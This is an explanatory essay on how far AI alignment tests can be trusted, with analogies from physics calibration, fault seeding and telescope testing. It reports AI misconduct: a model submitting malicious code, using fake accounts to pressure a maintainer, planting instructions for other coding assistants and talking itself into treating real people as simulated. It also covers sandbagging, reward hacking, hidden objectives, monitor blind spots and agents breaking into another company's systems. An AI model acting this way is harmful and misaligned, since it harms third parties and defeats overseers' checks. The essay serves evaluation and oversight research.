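In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI's summary of its later investigation, says no real-world harm resulted.

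Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if AISI had invented them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this belief had caused the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let Mythos 5 continue. Another AI model simulated the internet, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach anyone. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would do harm.

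With about four additions of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. That one-sidedness is good evidence for what they call "motivated reasoning", in which a model persuades itself that what it was already doing is allowed.

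Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw the gap clearly in just three models.

### Why a lower attack rate is hard to read

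The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may partly explain this improvement, because Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness explains the newer models' behaviour.

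Simple arithmetic shows why the attack rate can't settle this. If a model recognises the test in a fraction a of runs, its overall attack rate is

a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose two models never attack when they recognise a test and attack half the time when they don't. If the older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 80%, the older attacks in 45% of test runs and the newer in 10%. The newer model looks more than four times safer, but both would attack half the time in real work that didn't resemble a test.

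Evaluators could compare only the runs in which neither model mentions a test. This would help, but it would still include runs in which a model noticed the test without mentioning it. The remaining runs might also differ in other ways, for instance because the model thought less about its actions. Opus 5.5 may still be better than Mythos 5. Its training may well have improved it, but the replays don't show by how much.

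Awareness of being tested can also raise the attack rate. A model that suspects it is being judged has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its environment is fake may conclude that an attack would hurt nobody. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that this OpenAI model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

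Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its targets are simulated, because Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated.

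## How to test a test: planted faults, independent instruments and reruns

Evaluators who suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test need to know how far to trust the test. This can be hard to settle because of a circular problem that the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. An instrument is good if it gives the right result, but when nobody knows the right result, finding it requires a good instrument.

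### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. It registered about seven peaks a day, far more than cosmologists thought possible.

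Six other experiments found no gravitational waves. According to Feiten's summary of Collins's argument, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber found fault with all six, and some of Weber's own critics found fault with five. A null result could mean that there were no waves or that the detector was bad. When Collins interviewed the scientists, they admitted judging each other's work partly by reputation, laboratory size and even nationality. Collins concluded that no purely scientific criterion was available. Feiten rightly objects that scientists may use bad criteria even when good ones exist.

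Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that physicists can check an instrument without knowing the answer in advance. They can feed it a known signal, compare it with an instrument that works differently, or change something and see whether the reading changes as it should. Perovic's *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017) attributes to Franklin the view that calibration supports a result independently of how anyone interprets it.

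Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending electrostatic pulses into the bars, and they eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. The results suggested that the critics' detectors were at least as sensitive as his.

Collins answered that this works only if a pulse affects the bar in nearly the same way as a gravitational wave would. One researcher doubted that it did, because the pulse pushed on one end of the bar and a wave would act on all of it. Weber preferred a signal-processing method that did badly on the pulses but found more gravitational waves, and he defended it by inferring that the waves were not short pulses. That inference assumes the disputed waves were real. Some critics also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found nothing.

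Weber also made a plainer mistake. He reported that his detector and one in Rochester, New York, had responded at the same moments, but the two records used different time zones, so the matching events were four hours apart. Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* says that virtually all physicists had rejected his claim to have detected gravitational waves by about 1975, although Weber defended it until his death in 2000.

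Franklin's argument about Weber is more convincing than Collins's. Several checks with different weaknesses all counted against Weber's claim, and finding the time-zone mistake required no theory of gravitational waves. But Collins was right that calibration depends on the known signal resembling the unknown one. Nobody doubts that resemblance when using a standard weight to check a parcel scale, but establishing it is most of the difficulty in testing an AI model that might be hiding something.

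In September 2010 a few physicists in the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a false gravitational wave to their detectors' data. Their colleagues analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. This tested the software and the people as well as the detectors, before LIGO recorded its first real wave in 2015.

### Counting the faults that testers miss

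Programmers do something similar by planting faults in software. Harlan Mills of IBM described the method, called fault seeding, in *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* (1972). It works like counting fish in a lake. A biologist marks 50 fish, releases them and later nets 40 of them. The net caught 80% of the marked fish, so it probably caught about 80% of the unmarked ones too.

Suppose a manager plants 50 faults in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 40 of them plus 24 natural faults. The estimated number of natural faults is

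natural faults found × planted faults / planted faults found = 24 × 50 / 40 = 30

so about six remain. With only 50 planted faults, chance alone makes the 80% uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, which puts the number remaining anywhere from 2 to 11.

A bigger uncertainty is whether natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, the share of planted faults a test catches will overstate how well it catches natural ones.

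| Share of natural faults that testers find | Natural faults in total | Still in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as for planted faults | 30 | 6 |
| 60% | 40 | 16 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 |
| 20% | 120 | 96 |

Planting more faults would narrow the 11-point margin but would not show which row is true, because the testers' records look the same in every row.

Seeding can also help testers estimate how much to trust a test that finds no natural faults. Suppose they find all 19 planted faults and nothing else. If the program had one natural fault that was just as easy to find, the chance that it would be the last of the 20 to turn up is 1 in 20. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that no such fault is left, but a fault that is much harder to find could easily still be there.

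Planted faults are best at exposing an instrument that doesn't respond at all. Technicians found that Mars Polar Lander's sensors were miswired by pushing on its footpads. Planted faults are much worse at exposing a constant error. If the clerk at the parcel depot adds a 1 kg weight to a parcel, the reading goes up by exactly 1 kg, even though the scale still reads 2 kg too low. Hubble's null corrector would also have passed such a test, because it would have shown a bump of known height on the mirror quite accurately while still comparing the rest of the surface with the wrong shape.

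### Models with a flaw put in on purpose

AI researchers now train models to have a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to conceal why. It also exploited some of the quirks left out of this second round, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

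Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim.

One team's failure doesn't prove that access made the difference, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. But access probably mattered a lot, because the training data contained the invented documents, and an auditor who searched for the right words could read about the flaw there. A flaw that developed by accident would be unlikely to come with a written explanation.

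AI auditors have done less well. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent that investigated the same model found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, so researchers can compare auditing methods across many examples. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Some tools that worked well when researchers tested them alone did not help an AI auditor that had to decide how to use them.

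The least encouraging result is that testers couldn't reliably detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. Some models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers didn't reveal the sandbagging, and tools that read the models' internal activity raised false alarms about models that weren't sandbagging.

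The main objection to all these experiments is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Collins made the same point about the electrostatic pulses. The way researchers create their examples does matter. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful artificial attacks, depending on how they were generated.

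Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often train them to resist discovery. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a set of natural flaws that auditors missed, and those are hard to collect because they went unnoticed.

An audit that misses a planted flaw is more informative than one that finds it. Auditors who miss the flaw have little reason to trust their own methods when they find no flaws in another model, while finding it shows only that they can find flaws of that sort.

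### What NASA did differently with Webb

An independent instrument can find the constant errors that planted faults miss. NASA had the Hubble mirror in mind when it planned the tests of the James Webb Space Telescope, which it launched in December 2021 to about 1.5 million km from Earth, much too far for a shuttle to go and repair it.

Tinsley ground and polished the 18 segments of Webb's 6.5-metre main mirror, using three kinds of instrument as the surface improved. A mechanical probe measured the rough surface by touch. An infrared sensor then measured it while it was still too rough for visible light, and an interferometer with a computer-generated hologram guided the final polishing. A gross error in the hologram should have shown up as a disagreement between the infrared sensor and the interferometer when Tinsley switched from one to the other. Perkin-Elmer had missed a similar chance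 to catch an error when it changed null correctors.

In 2017 NASA put the assembled telescope in a vacuum chamber at the Johnson Space Center in Houston and cooled it to its working temperature. In one test, an interferometer above the main mirror measured it through a null corrector. In another, light from sources inside the telescope travelled out to three flat mirrors, each about 1.5 metres across, and back through the telescope to its cameras. The second test didn't use the null corrector, so an error in the corrector couldn't have affected the result.

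Webb's three flat mirrors, each nearly a quarter as wide as the main mirror, covered only parts of it, but that was enough to check for gross errors. Perkin-Elmer's review team had suggested the same kind of partial check for Hubble, using a single flat mirror an eighth as wide as the main one.

When Webb began work in 2022, its images were sharper than NASA had required. That doesn't prove the extra tests were necessary, because a telescope with no gross error would have worked just as well without them.

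### Reading a model's internal activity

The nearest equivalent for an AI model is interpretability, the study of what happens inside it. Most evaluations are based on what a model writes or does. A probe is a small program that checks the model's internal activity for a particular pattern, and it can sometimes detect information missing from the model's written output.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a higher score. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that look for this signal while the model is working. Such a probe could warn evaluators that a high score may come from cheating, even if the grader had accepted the work.

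Evaluators need this second instrument more as the first gets worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers worry about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

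Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has also moved away from its original goal of fully understanding a model's mechanisms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and now measures its progress by whether its methods help with specific problems.

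A probe that falls short as a primary defence can still be a useful cross-check, just as a bathroom scale can expose a bad depot scale. But a probe is less independent than it looks. Researchers usually train it on examples labelled as cheating or honest work. If an AI grader supplied the labels, the probe may learn the grader's mistakes, and agreement between the two would be little evidence that the grader is right. The probe would also need calibrating, most obviously with planted flaws, which may not resemble natural ones.

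### Repeating a test after a repair

Mars Polar Lander's leg test was set up wrongly and wasn't repeated after the mistake was corrected. JPL's board concluded that teams should rerun any important test after fixing a mistake in its setup. Even a rule this obvious needs writing down, because the problem feels solved once the mistake is corrected, and the schedule has no time for another test.

How much of a test AI evaluators have to repeat depends on what was wrong with it. If the grader was faulty and the evaluators saved the model's answers, they can grade those answers again. If the environment was faulty, the model has to redo the tasks, because it might have acted differently in a working environment. If the correct answers had leaked into the model's training data, the evaluators need new questions, because even a full rerun would produce the same false pass.

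A recent example involves monitors, the programs that watch AI agents for misbehaviour. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. Because no monitor was connected to the earlier runs, the lack of alarms from them is not evidence of how the agents behaved. Finding out would require running the monitor on the saved logs.

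### Who may check, and what they may publish

Perkin-Elmer kept its quality staff out of the room where engineers assembled the null correctors. Outside evaluators of AI models have often had similarly limited access, testing only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

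In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says they received company equipment, office space and use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to understand how evaluations go wrong and should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

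The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used that exception to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

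OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's job is the closest to testing a test, because it will review how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

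Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms with unusual openness. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' work. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and promises to report which requests OpenAI turned down.

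Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay of four months by six people. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further limit, which is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

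These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots", and the unreported doubts at Perkin-Elmer support this. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

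The access is still an improvement on testing only the finished model. An assessor who can read the logs can find out whether a monitor was connected, which no published score would show. The limits on publication mainly affect readers, who have to accept the assessor's judgement when the evidence is secret, much as Perkin-Elmer's managers accepted the word "certified". This matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

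A British parliamentary committee has asked to see that evidence. Anthropic declined on 4 December 2026, citing commercial sensitivity. The committee's chair replied the same day (Byrne, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026) that this did not justify withholding the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, even if it justified not publishing it. The chair asked for a copy by 11 December.
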